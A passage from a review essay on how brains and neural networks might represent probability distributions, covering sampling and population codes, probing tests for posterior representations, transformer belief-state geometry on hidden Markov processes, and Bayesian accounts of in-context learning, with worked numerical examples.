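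In a *sampling code*, by contrast, the activity at each moment is a random draw from the posterior. If a neuron stands for the intensity of a stripe in an image, and the posterior for that intensity is centred on 5, the neuron's activity fluctuates around 5. The fluctuations are small when the image is clear and large when it is murky. The main prediction of *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) is that the variability of cortical responses, rather than their average, directly encodes perceptual uncertainty.

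Data support both theories. But Haefner, Beck and colleagues (2024) point out in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* that it is often unclear how well the data exclude the alternatives, and that few studies compare several codes directly.

### The experimenter's variable and the brain's own

The two theories may not be rivals, because their supporters usually have different variables in mind. *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding* (Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of thinking about inference in the brain. In *Bayesian decoding*, the question is what an observer of the neural activity could infer about a quantity the experimenter chose, such as the orientation of a striped pattern. In *Bayesian encoding*, the brain is supposed to have learned a model of the world with its own latent variables, and the question is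 how neurons represent the posterior over those variables. "Likelihood" therefore means the probability of the neural response given the stimulus in decoding, but the probability of the image given the latent variables in the brain's model in encoding.

Lange and colleagues showed with a simple model of primary visual cortex that one population can fit both theories. In the brain's model, every image is a sum of many small features plus noise. Each neuron stands for the intensity of one feature, and its activity is a series of samples from the posterior for that intensity, so this is a sampling code. The experimenter now shows striped patterns and asks what the samples reveal about their orientation, s. With enough samples, the answer is

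P(s given the samples) ∝ g(s) × exp(h(s) · x̄)

where x̄ lists the average activity of each neuron, and g and h depend on the images the experimenter uses. The logarithm is linear in the average activity, which makes the same neurons a probabilistic population code for orientation.

The decoded posterior can carry very little information about the brain's own uncertainty. Suppose one neuron's samples average 3, and their spread around that average grows from about one unit to about three. The posterior for the feature is now three times as wide, but the decoded posterior for orientation stays the same because the average has not changed. Lange and colleagues point out that even neurons holding a single best guess for each feature, rather than samples, would form a linear population code for orientation. A decoding test could therefore find a distribution over the experimenter's variable in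 a brain that represented no distributions over its own latent variables.

The weights h(s) also change with the images, so a later brain area would have to learn new weights for stripes of a different width. The experimenter's decoder learns its weights by training on the experimenter's task. Decoding a posterior over orientation supports the claim that the neural activity carries information about orientation, but it leaves open whether any brain area has learned the weights or whether the brain infers orientation at all.

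Testing the encoding view directly is hard because nobody knows the brain's model. Gabor Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner (2025), in *How to test Bayesian models using neural data*, note that the same responses can imply different codes under different assumptions about that model. They propose to test the model first, using *metamers*, different stimuli that lead to the same posterior. In the moving-dots task, the measurements 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1 are a metamer of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 because both sets add to 1.2. If an area encodes only the posterior, its responses to both should be indistinguishable, whatever the code. A layer that copies the measurements would fail this test, even though a decoder can recover the posterior from it.

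Once a model has passed the first test, Lengyel and colleagues propose testing the code by looking for a stimulus whose posterior is a mixture of the posteriors for other stimuli. In a sampling code, the full distribution of responses to that stimulus should be the same mixture of the response distributions for the others. A probabilistic population code need not behave this way. So far they have illustrated both tests in simulations.

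### Likelihoods in visual cortex

The best-known recordings in this debate come from *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (2020). Walker, Cotton, Ma and Tolias recorded populations of neurons in primary visual cortex while macaques sorted striped patterns into two categories by orientation. A good decision in this task depends on how uncertain the animal is.

This can happen when the categories share an average orientation but differ in spread. Suppose one has a standard deviation of 3° and the other 15°. An observer whose measurements have noise of 2° should choose the wide category when the measured tilt exceeds 6.3°. With noise of 8°, the best boundary moves out to 11.6°, because the narrow category now often produces large measurements too. An observer who measures a tilt of 9° should therefore choose the wide category in the first case and the narrow one in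 the second, so the best estimate of the orientation is not enough to determine the choice.

Walker and his co-authors trained a deep neural network to turn the population's response on each trial into a likelihood function, a curve giving the probability of that response for every possible orientation. The curves predicted the monkeys' decisions better than a single estimate of orientation did, even after controlling for the actual orientation. The width of the curve therefore varies with the monkeys' behaviour. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone. It supports the information claim for both the orientation and its uncertainty, and suggests that the information matters for behaviour. It doesn't show that visual cortex represents a likelihood function explicitly, since a deep network was used to extract it.

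The experiment also couldn't determine whether the neurons encode the likelihood or the posterior. If the prior never changes, anyone who knows one can calculate the other, and a flexible decoder can learn to output either. Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, worked out how an experiment could distinguish them. Supporters of *likelihood coding* think that early sensory areas encode only the evidence and that later areas add the prior. Supporters of *posterior coding* think that early areas already combine the evidence with the prior, which they receive through signals from higher areas.

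The proposed experiment has two contexts with different priors, and the animal always knows which context it is in. In the moving-dots task, the dots might drift right on 90% of trials in context A and on 10% in context B. A measurement of 0.8 then gives a posterior for "right" of 0.978 in A and 0.355 in B. A likelihood-coding population responds identically to this measurement in both contexts. If a decoder is trained to output the posterior from that response alone, its best output in both contexts is 0.832, the posterior under the average prior. A decoder that outputs the likelihood avoids this error, because the researcher can combine its output with each context's prior.

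In a population that codes the posterior, the decoder trained to output the likelihood is at a disadvantage instead. A measurement of −1.1 in A and one of +1.1 in B both give a posterior of 0.5, so they produce the same response and the decoder can't distinguish them.

Kuo and Walker call the expected difference in performance between the two decoders the *information gap*. In their simulations, which used up to 500 neurons and 30,000 trials, the actual difference in performance approached the calculated gap. Posterior coding was much harder to establish. Its gap was up to ten times smaller, because only pairs of measurements that lead to the same posterior in both contexts contribute to it. The choice of priors also matters, because the contexts hardly differ if the priors are too similar, and the same stimulus rarely appears in both contexts if the priors are too far apart. For faint patterns,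 priors centred about 30° apart, each with a standard deviation of about 20°, are a good compromise.

Kuo and Walker also applied both decoders to 169 recording sessions from a public Allen Institute dataset, in which all orientations were equally likely throughout. The average difference between the decoders was 0.0024, with a standard deviation of 0.064, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their theory predicts this result, so collecting more sessions of this kind can't settle the question.

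The mouse experiment by Findling and colleagues, described earlier, did vary the prior, and a decoder could recover it from activity in primary visual cortex just before the stimulus appeared. This makes a pure likelihood code less plausible in mice, but it doesn't show posterior coding, which requires the response to the stimulus itself to combine the evidence with the prior in the right proportions.

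### A module in a new network

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, and because they choose the task, they can know the posterior exactly. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* (2017), Orhan and Ma trained ordinary networks on tasks such as estimating a stimulus from two noisy cues, using feedback that contained no probabilities. The networks still made near-optimal estimates, and Orhan and Ma asked whether the networks' internal activity also represented the uncertainty.

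According to Kalburge and Lengyel, Orhan and Ma trained a network on two cues, froze it, and connected its hidden layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally. For example, suppose the first two cues together suggest a value of 10, and the third suggests 20 with a standard deviation of 2. If the estimate of 10 has a standard deviation of 1, the best combined estimate is 12. If its standard deviation is 2, the best combined estimate is 15. If the frozen layer passed on only the number 10, the larger network could not produce the right answer in both cases. The frozen layer must therefore carry information about reliability as well as the estimate.

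This is a version of the transfer test, which was used earlier to test behaviour. It can't establish as much here, because the larger network receives everything in the hidden layer. If the layer had copied the two cues, the larger network would have received all three cues in raw form and could have combined them itself. Kalburge and Lengyel call a network that copies its inputs in this way a *copycat*. Since a copycat would also pass the test, the graft shows only that the layer is sufficient for the posterior, which is the information claim.

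### Probing for the posterior and for the input

Kalburge and Lengyel propose a stricter test, which they call the *functional information bottleneck*. A layer should keep what it needs for the posterior and discard the rest of the input, a requirement known as *minimality*. If X is the input, z the latent variable and r the activity of the layer, the ideal layer

minimises I(X; r), subject to I(z; X given r) ≤ α

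I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The constraint requires that once r is known, the input reveals almost nothing more about z, within a small tolerance α. Among the layers that meet this constraint, the best one reveals the least about the input.

Mutual information is very hard to measure in a network, so Kalburge and Lengyel use the success of trained probes instead. A *posterior probe* is trained to recover the posterior from the layer, and an *input probe* is trained to reconstruct the input. If a layer copied the measurements 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1, an input probe would recover all three. If the layer kept only their sum, the probe's best guess would be 0.4 for each, and two of the guesses would be off by 0.5. A posterior probe would succeed on both layers.

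A layer is a *strong* probabilistic representation if it contains the posterior and has irreversibly lost all information irrelevant to it. Kalburge and Lengyel recognise that this can be a bad design, because information that is useless for one task may be needed for the next. They also define a *weak* representation, in which the layer may retain other details as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior and ignore the rest. They test for this by training a linear posterior probe and comparing it with a nonlinear one.

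They applied these probes to three tasks similar to those that had seemed to produce probabilistic representations. In *cue combination*, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same stimulus, and the network has to estimate its value. In *coordinate transformation*, each group responds to a different stimulus, and the network has to estimate their sum, just as adding the direction of the eyes to an object's position on the retina gives the object's direction relative to the head. The strength of each group's response varies from trial to trial, as it would if the contrast of the stimulus changed. The networks for both tasks had one hidden layer of 200 neurons and were trained only on the squared error of their estimates.

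In the remaining task, a hidden value changes over 40 steps. At each step it shrinks to three quarters of its previous size and receives a random push, and the network receives a noisy observation of it. When the noise level is known, the optimal procedure is the *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next value and then moves its prediction part of the way towards the new observation. In this task, it eventually moves about 42% of the way at each step if the observation noise has a variance of 1, and about 71% if the variance is 0.25. The filter has to store only its latest estimate and that estimate's uncertainty. Kalburge and Lengyel did not give the networks the noise level, which varied between trials, so the optimal observer also had to infer it. These networks had 13 hidden neurons and were recurrent, meaning that they carry activity forward from one step to the next.

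Kalburge and Lengyel compared each trained network with two artificial benchmarks, a copycat and a probabilistic population code that they constructed from the true posterior. For the changing quantity, the copycat stored only the 13 most recent observations, so it had no more memory than the network. They also calculated how well a probe would do if the layer contained the correct average of each posterior but no information about its width. A probe can score fairly well on the average alone, so without this comparison a researcher might mistake a good score for evidence that the layer encodes uncertainty.

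### What the trained networks kept

All the networks gave estimates close to the Bayesian optimum, even at most of the noise levels or response strengths missing from training, so the earlier results hold up as functional claims about the best estimate. The results from probing the hidden layers were less favourable.

| Task | Nonlinear posterior probe | Input probe | Linear posterior probe |
|---|---|---|---|
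| Cue combination | fairly accurate | recovers the input about as well as from the copycat | accurate, but also accurate on the copycat |
| Coordinate transformation | fairly accurate | recovers the input about as well as from the copycat | better than on the copycat, worse than on the population code |
| Changing quantity | worse than on either benchmark | recovers old observations poorly, but better than from an optimal filter | little sign of a linear code |

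In the first two tasks, the networks rearranged their input without discarding it. Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that these networks had re-encoded the input in a useful form but had not formed a strong representation of the posterior. The recurrent networks did forget some of their input, especially older observations, but the posterior was also harder to recover from them. Results on both the posterior probe and the compression test got worse as training went on.

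Particularly clear evidence of what the training rewarded comes from networks that Kalburge and Lengyel trained on weak responses in the cue-combination task and tested on stronger ones. The posterior first became easy to decode. Later in training, the layer began to lose information about the input, including about uncertainty. By the end, it resembled the comparison case with the correct average and a fixed width.

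This is less surprising given that the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the posterior. Two posteriors with the same mean require the same output, even if one is much wider than the other. The mean alone is therefore the most compact code for producing the output, and a layer that encoded the full posterior would be keeping unnecessary information. The experiment is a good test of whether full posteriors appear without being required, but it provides little evidence about whether networks can learn to represent them when a task needs them.

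The training also put little pressure on the networks to discard information. The networks for the first two tasks had 100 input neurons and 200 hidden ones, with no added noise or penalty for keeping information. Kalburge and Lengyel plan to test whether noise, different loss functions or other changes to the training would encourage compression.

They also reduced the hidden layer for the cue-combination task in stages from 200 neurons to six. A compact code was available because, with inputs of this kind, the posterior from one group of neurons depends on just two sums, the total number of spikes and the total weighted by each neuron's preferred stimulus. Two groups need at most four sums, and Kalburge and Lengyel also count four sufficient statistics. A network that had found this code should have performed well with very few neurons, but performance fell considerably as the layer shrank.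 This is better evidence against a hidden compact representation than the results with 200 neurons, because the smaller networks would have benefited from one.

The corresponding result for the recurrent networks is harder to interpret. These networks had only five hidden neurons, and they gave good estimates but encoded the posterior no better than the copycat did. Kalburge and Lengyel argue that so little memory should force a network to compress. But the noise could take any of five levels, and an exact solution needs a running estimate for each level and four more numbers for the levels' relative probabilities. Those nine numbers don't fit easily into five neurons, so the networks may have been too small to represent the exact posterior.

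### Does a representation have to discard its input?

A minimality test covers every irrelevant feature of the test inputs at once. If the input probe finds nothing beyond the posterior, the layer must ignore all of those features. Earlier tests of whether a signal follows the posterior vary one irrelevant feature at a time, such as contrast, so a researcher can always overlook another. Minimality also explains what is wrong with the copycat, which has not separated relevant from irrelevant information.

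The test doesn't help, however, when the input contains nothing to discard. In the first section's simplest task, anyone who knows the posterior can work out the single measurement, d, exactly. A wire that copies d is as compact as one that carries the posterior, so the copycat meets the strong standard. Most realistic inputs are richer, but this example shows that a network can meet the minimality standard without computing the posterior.

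A device can also calculate a posterior without strongly representing it. Suppose the multiplier from the first section, which carries out Bayes' rule step by step, also sends its three original measurements along a separate set of wires. It still calculates the posterior in the same way, but a probe on all the wires together can now recover the input, so the device no longer strongly represents the posterior. A probe on the output wire alone would reverse that result. The result therefore depends on which neurons the researcher groups together. Kalburge and Lengyel accept this, since they apply the test to particular circuits and not to whole brains or pathways. But it makes a negative result hard to interpret unless there is an independent reason for choosing that group. This matters for probes on transformers, which are built to preserve earlier information alongside new results.

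The view at the opposite extreme is that a layer represents whatever can be read out of it. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) define representation by a readout procedure, π. Activity h represents a signal s exactly when π(h) = s, regardless of what caused the activity. One attraction of this definition is that it allows for mistakes. If a person sees a rope and reports a snake, the activity represents a snake and so misrepresents the scene.

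Their experiments show how much detail can survive in a network. They took activity from image and language models, added large amounts of noise, and searched for an input that would produce the altered activity. They could reconstruct the original picture almost perfectly from the lower layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, even when the noise had reduced the correlation between the original and altered activity to 0.3. Reconstruction from the lower layers also worked very well in the language models BERT and OPT-350m, but less well in GPT-2. They attribute this robustness largely to redundancy, since a layer with many neurons can record the same detail in many ways.

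This is a problem for a strict demand for minimality. Networks that recognise objects well can evidently preserve much of the picture in their middle layers. If keeping the input ruled out representing anything more abstract, those layers could represent almost nothing except pictures. But the search that Onoo and colleagues use runs the network repeatedly to find a matching input, which no later layer does. A detail that only such a search can recover may have no influence on the rest of the network. Kalburge and Lengyel similarly say of their own input probes that if only a very large one can reconstruct the input, simpler circuits may in effect have no access to it.

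If π can be any decoder, the readout definition is too permissive as an account of what it takes to represent a posterior. The layer that copies 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1 would then represent the posterior, and "represents" would mean only "carries the information". Lippl and colleagues warned about this pan-probabilism. The definition is much stricter if π has to be something the system itself does with the activity, as in the rope example, where π is the person's own report. The multiplier that assumes the wrong noise level would then misrepresent the posterior, and the copied measurements would represent a posterior only if the rest of the system turned them into one.

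The weak standard of Kalburge and Lengyel lies between these views and is closest to Marr's idea that a representation makes certain information explicit. A layer can keep the whole input as long as the posterior is easy to extract. But a successful linear probe alone can't rule out the copycat, because the posterior may already be explicit in the input, as it is in the moving-dots and cue-combination tasks. In the first, the log-odds are a linear function of the copied measurements. In the second, the simulated input neurons already form a probabilistic population code, so a linear probe works on a copy of them too.

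A fairer test of the representation claim is whether the posterior is easier to extract from the layer than from the input, and easier than it was before training. Of the two tasks with a single hidden layer, only coordinate transformation leaves room for improvement over the input, because there a linear probe does worse on the copied input than on a true population code. The trained networks did improve on the copied input, but the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was about the same as in untrained networks with random weights. The improvement therefore came from passing the input through a nonlinear layer, not from anything the networks had learned about the task.

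## What does it show that transformer activations mirror Bayesian belief states?

Kalburge and Lengyel trained their networks to estimate one value, which a network can do well without keeping a full posterior. Predicting a sequence requires keeping more information, because a detail that doesn't affect the next item may affect a later one. Researchers have therefore trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences for which they can calculate the exact posterior at every step.

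### The belief update

These sequences come from a *hidden Markov model*, a process with several hidden states. At each step it emits a visible token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The *belief state* is an ideal observer's posterior over the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a process that cycles through three states in a fixed order. We can call them Zero, One and Random. Zero always emits a 0, One always emits a 1, and Random emits either with equal probability.

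Each token has its own matrix. In the matrix for token 1, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits a 1 and moves to state j. If η is the row of current probabilities and T is the matrix for the observed token, then

new belief = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. The state Zero can't have emitted it. The state One always emits a 1 and moves to Random, so it contributes 1/3 to Random. Random emits a 1 half the time and moves to Zero, so it contributes 1/6 to Zero. Dividing these contributions by their sum, 1/2, gives 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. This is Bayes' rule, except that the matrix moves the process forward as well as supplying the likelihood.

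| Tokens seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next token is 1 | If it is, chance of another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Three of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. An observer who kept only the current prediction would make worse predictions later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a transformer to track the full belief, even when it is trained only to predict the next token.

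### A fractal in 64 dimensions

Their main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences produces a fractal.

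Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from this process without showing it the hidden states. At each position in a sequence, the transformer has a list of 64 numbers, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. After training, the researchers recorded the final-layer activity for every possible input and used linear regression to find the best map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The mapped activity closely reproduced the fractal.

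A regression with 64 variables might produce a desired shape from unrelated activity, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

These results support a strong form of the information claim, because a linear map is enough to extract the posterior. The improvement during training also matters, because a probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and decoded the beliefs with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93 (1 would be a perfect fit). Decoding from untrained transformers of the same design worked almost as well, and a decoder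 given only the last four tokens did as well or better.

The fractal can also be explained more simply if the network keeps only the next-token probabilities it was trained to predict. In Mess3, the chance that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A, and the same formula holds for the other tokens and their states. The beliefs therefore add no information to the next-token probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can distinguish beliefs from next-token probabilities for this process.

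### Beliefs that give the same prediction

Shai and colleagues addressed this problem with another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a new triple is about to begin gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, and so does an observer who has just seen a triple begin with 0. If the next token is a 1, only the second observer can be sure that another 1 will follow.

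The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map as before, then compared distances between pairs of beliefs with distances between the corresponding points in the network's activity. The R² was 0.95, but only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The good match with belief distances is partly a result of the method, because the regression was fitted to predict the beliefs. But if the activity had contained only the next-token probabilities, no linear map could have distinguished beliefs that give the same prediction.

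The map worked only when the researchers joined the activity of all the layers into one long list. No single layer contained the whole belief geometry. Shai and colleagues explain that the final layer can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. That reasonably explains the final layer, but the need to join the layers makes the representation claim harder to support, because no component of a transformer receives the joined list. Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier positions, reads the layers one at a time, so the network might use the pieces without putting them together. The result shows that the network as a whole carries the belief, which is only the information claim.

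A transformer doesn't need to represent the beliefs linearly to predict perfectly on this task either. Shai and colleagues cite a counterexample that Rick Goldstein built by hand. Training therefore led to one of several possible solutions.

They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updating. The network could calculate the belief after ten tokens from the belief after nine, as in the formula above, or from scratch using all ten tokens. Either method would produce the same points in the triangle.

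### Adding up the tokens in parallel

The architecture rules out the strictest form of step-by-step updating, in which each belief is computed from the finished belief before it. A transformer processes all positions at once, so at each layer a position can use what earlier positions had computed by the previous layer, but not what they are computing now. Strict updating can therefore advance only one step per layer, and the four-layer network could not have performed ten such updates in sequence.

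Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention could do instead. An attention head, the basic unit of attention, computes a weighted sum of vectors, one from each position up to the current one. The researchers proposed that it approximates the belief by adding a separate correction for every token:

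constrained belief = prior + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − prior)

Suppose a Mess3 process stays in its state with probability 0.7, moves to each other state with probability 0.15, and emits the matching letter with probability 0.6. Seeing an A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.600, a correction of 0.267. The correction for an A one step earlier is 0.55 times as large, because the state may have changed since. This factor is 1 − 3 × 0.15, and it applies again for each further step back.

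| Tokens seen | Exact probability of state A | Constrained value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a very long run of A | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The exact update gives each new A less weight as the observer becomes more certain. The constrained sum can't do this, since each correction depends only on the token and its distance. With the more informative letters of the original experiment, the constrained sum would give 1.29 after two As in a row, which is too large to be a probability.

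Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and found much of what the formula predicts. The attention weights fell with distance by about the predicted factor, almost regardless of which letters appeared. The vectors the head added for the three letters pointed towards the corners of a triangle. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained formula and differed visibly from the fractal of exact beliefs. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, warped this fractal into the one for exact beliefs.

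The theory also predicts a case in which a single attention head fails. If the process always leaves its current state and moves to one of the others with equal probability, the factor becomes −0.5. Observing an A then makes state A less likely one step later and more likely two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't reproduce this alternation. As predicted, one-head networks learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, while two-head networks solved the problem with heads that had opposite effects.

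This is mechanistic evidence that a probe can't provide, because the theory specifies the weights and intermediate activity as well as the output. The evidence counts against the claim that these networks run the step-by-step update. The attention head adds corrections that training has stored in the weights, and it has no previous belief to multiply by a likelihood. But the account is incomplete. The match is closest when the letters are only moderately informative, the vectors for the first two positions have the opposite sign to the prediction, and nobody has worked out a formula for the final warping.

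Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, also found a one-layer transformer that did not seem to use the recursive procedure. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens, and its output weights closely matched those of a predictor that uses only the last eight tokens.

### A hidden variable in ordinary text

All these networks learned toy languages in which the hidden process determined everything. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to make the test more realistic by adding one known latent variable to text from a language model.

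The teacher, the model that generated the text, was Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of components, to choose eight unrelated directions in the teacher's activity. As the teacher generated each token, Jerpelea pushed its activity along one of these directions, which changed the word probabilities slightly but left the text looking natural. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

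Jerpelea could calculate the teacher's word probabilities under each of the eight settings, so he could run the exact belief update on the text. This ideal observer correctly identified the active direction for 76.2% of tokens. He then trained a student transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of the text and tried to decode the observer's posterior from the student's activity. Decoding from the best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and the decoded beliefs correctly identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

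Much of this success doesn't depend on having learned the ring. Another student was trained on text with the same eight directions, but with the hidden state equally likely to jump to any of the other seven. On the ring text, its activity still gave an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52%. Recognising the style of each direction and learning that directions tend to persist were evidently enough for most of the success.

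Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to knowledge of which states can follow which. To check this, he compared the two students on only the opening stretch of each document, before the first change of state, where that knowledge should be of little use. They did equally well there, so it is unlikely that the first student was just better at recognising the eight directions.

The first student also seemed to have learned the order of the states. Jerpelea averaged its activity for each state, again using only the opening stretches so that traces of a neighbouring state alone couldn't create a ring. He then measured how well a circle fitted the eight averages in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, whereas for the other student it didn't stand out. The circle accounted for only 38% of the variation among the averages.

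The experiment supports an approximate information claim about a variable that makes up a small part of ordinary-looking text. It gives less support to the idea that the student calculates exact posteriors, because the linear readout didn't capture half of the variation in the observer's beliefs. Jerpelea didn't change the student's activity, so the experiment can't show whether the student's predictions depend on the decoded beliefs.

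### Changing the belief

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this in the original Mess3 network. They made the smallest change to its final activity that would make a probe output a chosen belief, then compared the network's new predictions with those the belief implies.

With an ordinary regression probe, the kind Shai and colleagues had used, the predictions barely changed. The probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, but it relied on activity that had little effect on the network's output. Suppose, for example, that one direction in the activity has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the belief, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. If the directions are uncorrelated, regression gives each a weight equal to its covariance divided by its variance, which is 0.25 for the first and 10 for the second. The smallest edit that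 raises the probe's reading by 1 changes the second direction by about 0.1 and leaves the first almost untouched, so if only the first affects the output, the edit barely changes the output. In the real network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

*Ridge regression* avoids this by penalising large weights. In the example, a penalty equivalent to adding 0.1 to each variance changes the weights to 0.244 and 0.01, so the smallest edit now mostly moves the first direction. In the Mess3 network, the best ridge probe had about 42 times the decoding error of the ordinary one, and its version of the fractal was visibly distorted. But when Emneby and colleagues used the ridge probe to change the belief, the predictions mostly shifted as Bayes' rule implies, and the mean squared mismatch fell from 0.214 to 0.002.

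So the original network uses activity that corresponds roughly to the beliefs, although the most accurate picture of the fractal came from a probe whose directions had almost no effect. This is some evidence for the representation claim, but it is limited because the edit was made at the end of the network. The only step left there is to turn activity into a prediction, and in Mess3 the belief and the prediction are equivalent. The experiment doesn't show that the network uses one belief to compute the next.

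Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) changed beliefs more selectively in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers on sequences from two processes that respond to each other's outputs. The posterior for such a pair can split into a separate distribution for each process. If one process has three hidden states and the other six, the joint distribution takes 17 numbers, but the two separate distributions take 7. The trained transformers kept the two beliefs in separate parts of their activity. When the researchers replaced one belief with its value from a different sequence, the change closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. Blending the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, which would be surprising if the network had memorised an answer for each sequence. The method did not work for every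 process they tried.

Balcells and colleagues did similar experiments on six open language models that had not been trained on these processes. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models and decoded the beliefs from its activity with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activity gave the beliefs more accurately than the exact next-token probabilities could have, so it contained information beyond the models' current prediction. When the researchers inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

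The edits worked best in the last third of the layers. When Balcells and colleagues edited early layers, later layers often removed the change and restored the original prediction. A network that relied only on the stored belief could not have done this, so the later layers were probably recovering information from elsewhere in the activations.

Every belief implies a next-token prediction, so an edit may work only by changing that prediction. Balcells and colleagues made some edits that left the next-token probabilities unchanged, and could still decode the changed beliefs in later layers. They did not establish whether these changes affect predictions at later positions.

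The process that repeats 0, 1, random bit provides an example of such an effect. After the tokens 1, 0, an experimenter could replace the belief with certainty that the process is in Random. The next token would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if a 1 came next, a network that computes each belief from the last would give another 1 a probability of zero instead of one half. A network that goes back to the tokens themselves would still give it one half.

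## Can a network make Bayesian predictions by a different procedure?

Piotrowski and colleagues' one-layer transformers predicted hidden processes well by adding up corrections, without updating a belief step by step. A network that learns a new task from its prompt can also predict well without following that step-by-step procedure. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations can translate the next word in the list without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. To do it well, a network has to infer the task from a few examples. For simple tasks, researchers can calculate the ideal Bayesian predictions and compare them with the network's.

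### Why training rewards Bayesian predictions

Suppose each training sequence records the tosses of a new coin. Half the coins land heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. After a single head, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A prediction averaged over the posterior is called the *posterior predictive*.

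Training can reward this answer without any reference to Bayes' rule. Among sequences that begin with a head, 68% continue with another. Language models train on *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If the network gives heads a probability of q, its average loss in bits is

−0.68 × log₂ q − 0.32 × log₂(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.68, where it equals 0.904. Answering 0.8 would cost 0.962.

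Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove that when training draws a fresh task for each sequence, the posterior predictive minimises the expected log loss. The proof applies to every architecture, so it gives a reason to expect Bayesian predictions but does not show how a network computes them. It assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, and it constrains predictions only for sequences that can occur in training.

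### One regression by three routes

In a standard test of in-context learning, the prompt contains pairs of numbers, x and y, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Suppose y equals an unknown slope times x, plus noise with variance 1. Each prompt has its own slope, drawn from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3). The best single guess for y at a new x is that x times the posterior mean of the slope, which we can calculate in three ways.

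The closed form does it in one go:

slope = Σxy / (1 + Σx²) = (2 + 6) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 8/6 = 1.333

The first 1 in the denominator is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Statisticians call this formula ridge regression. It is equivalent to the posterior mean, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses that equivalence to examine which algorithm a trained transformer follows.

We can also update the slope after each example, using the posterior from one example as the prior for the next:

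new slope = old slope + gain × (y − old slope × x)

gain = variance × x / (variance × x² + 1)

The slope starts at 0 with a variance of 1. For the example (1, 2), the gain is 1/2 and the error is 2, so the slope moves to 1 and its variance falls to 1/2. For (2, 3), the gain is 1/3 and the error is 1, so the slope moves to 1.333 and its variance falls to 1/6.

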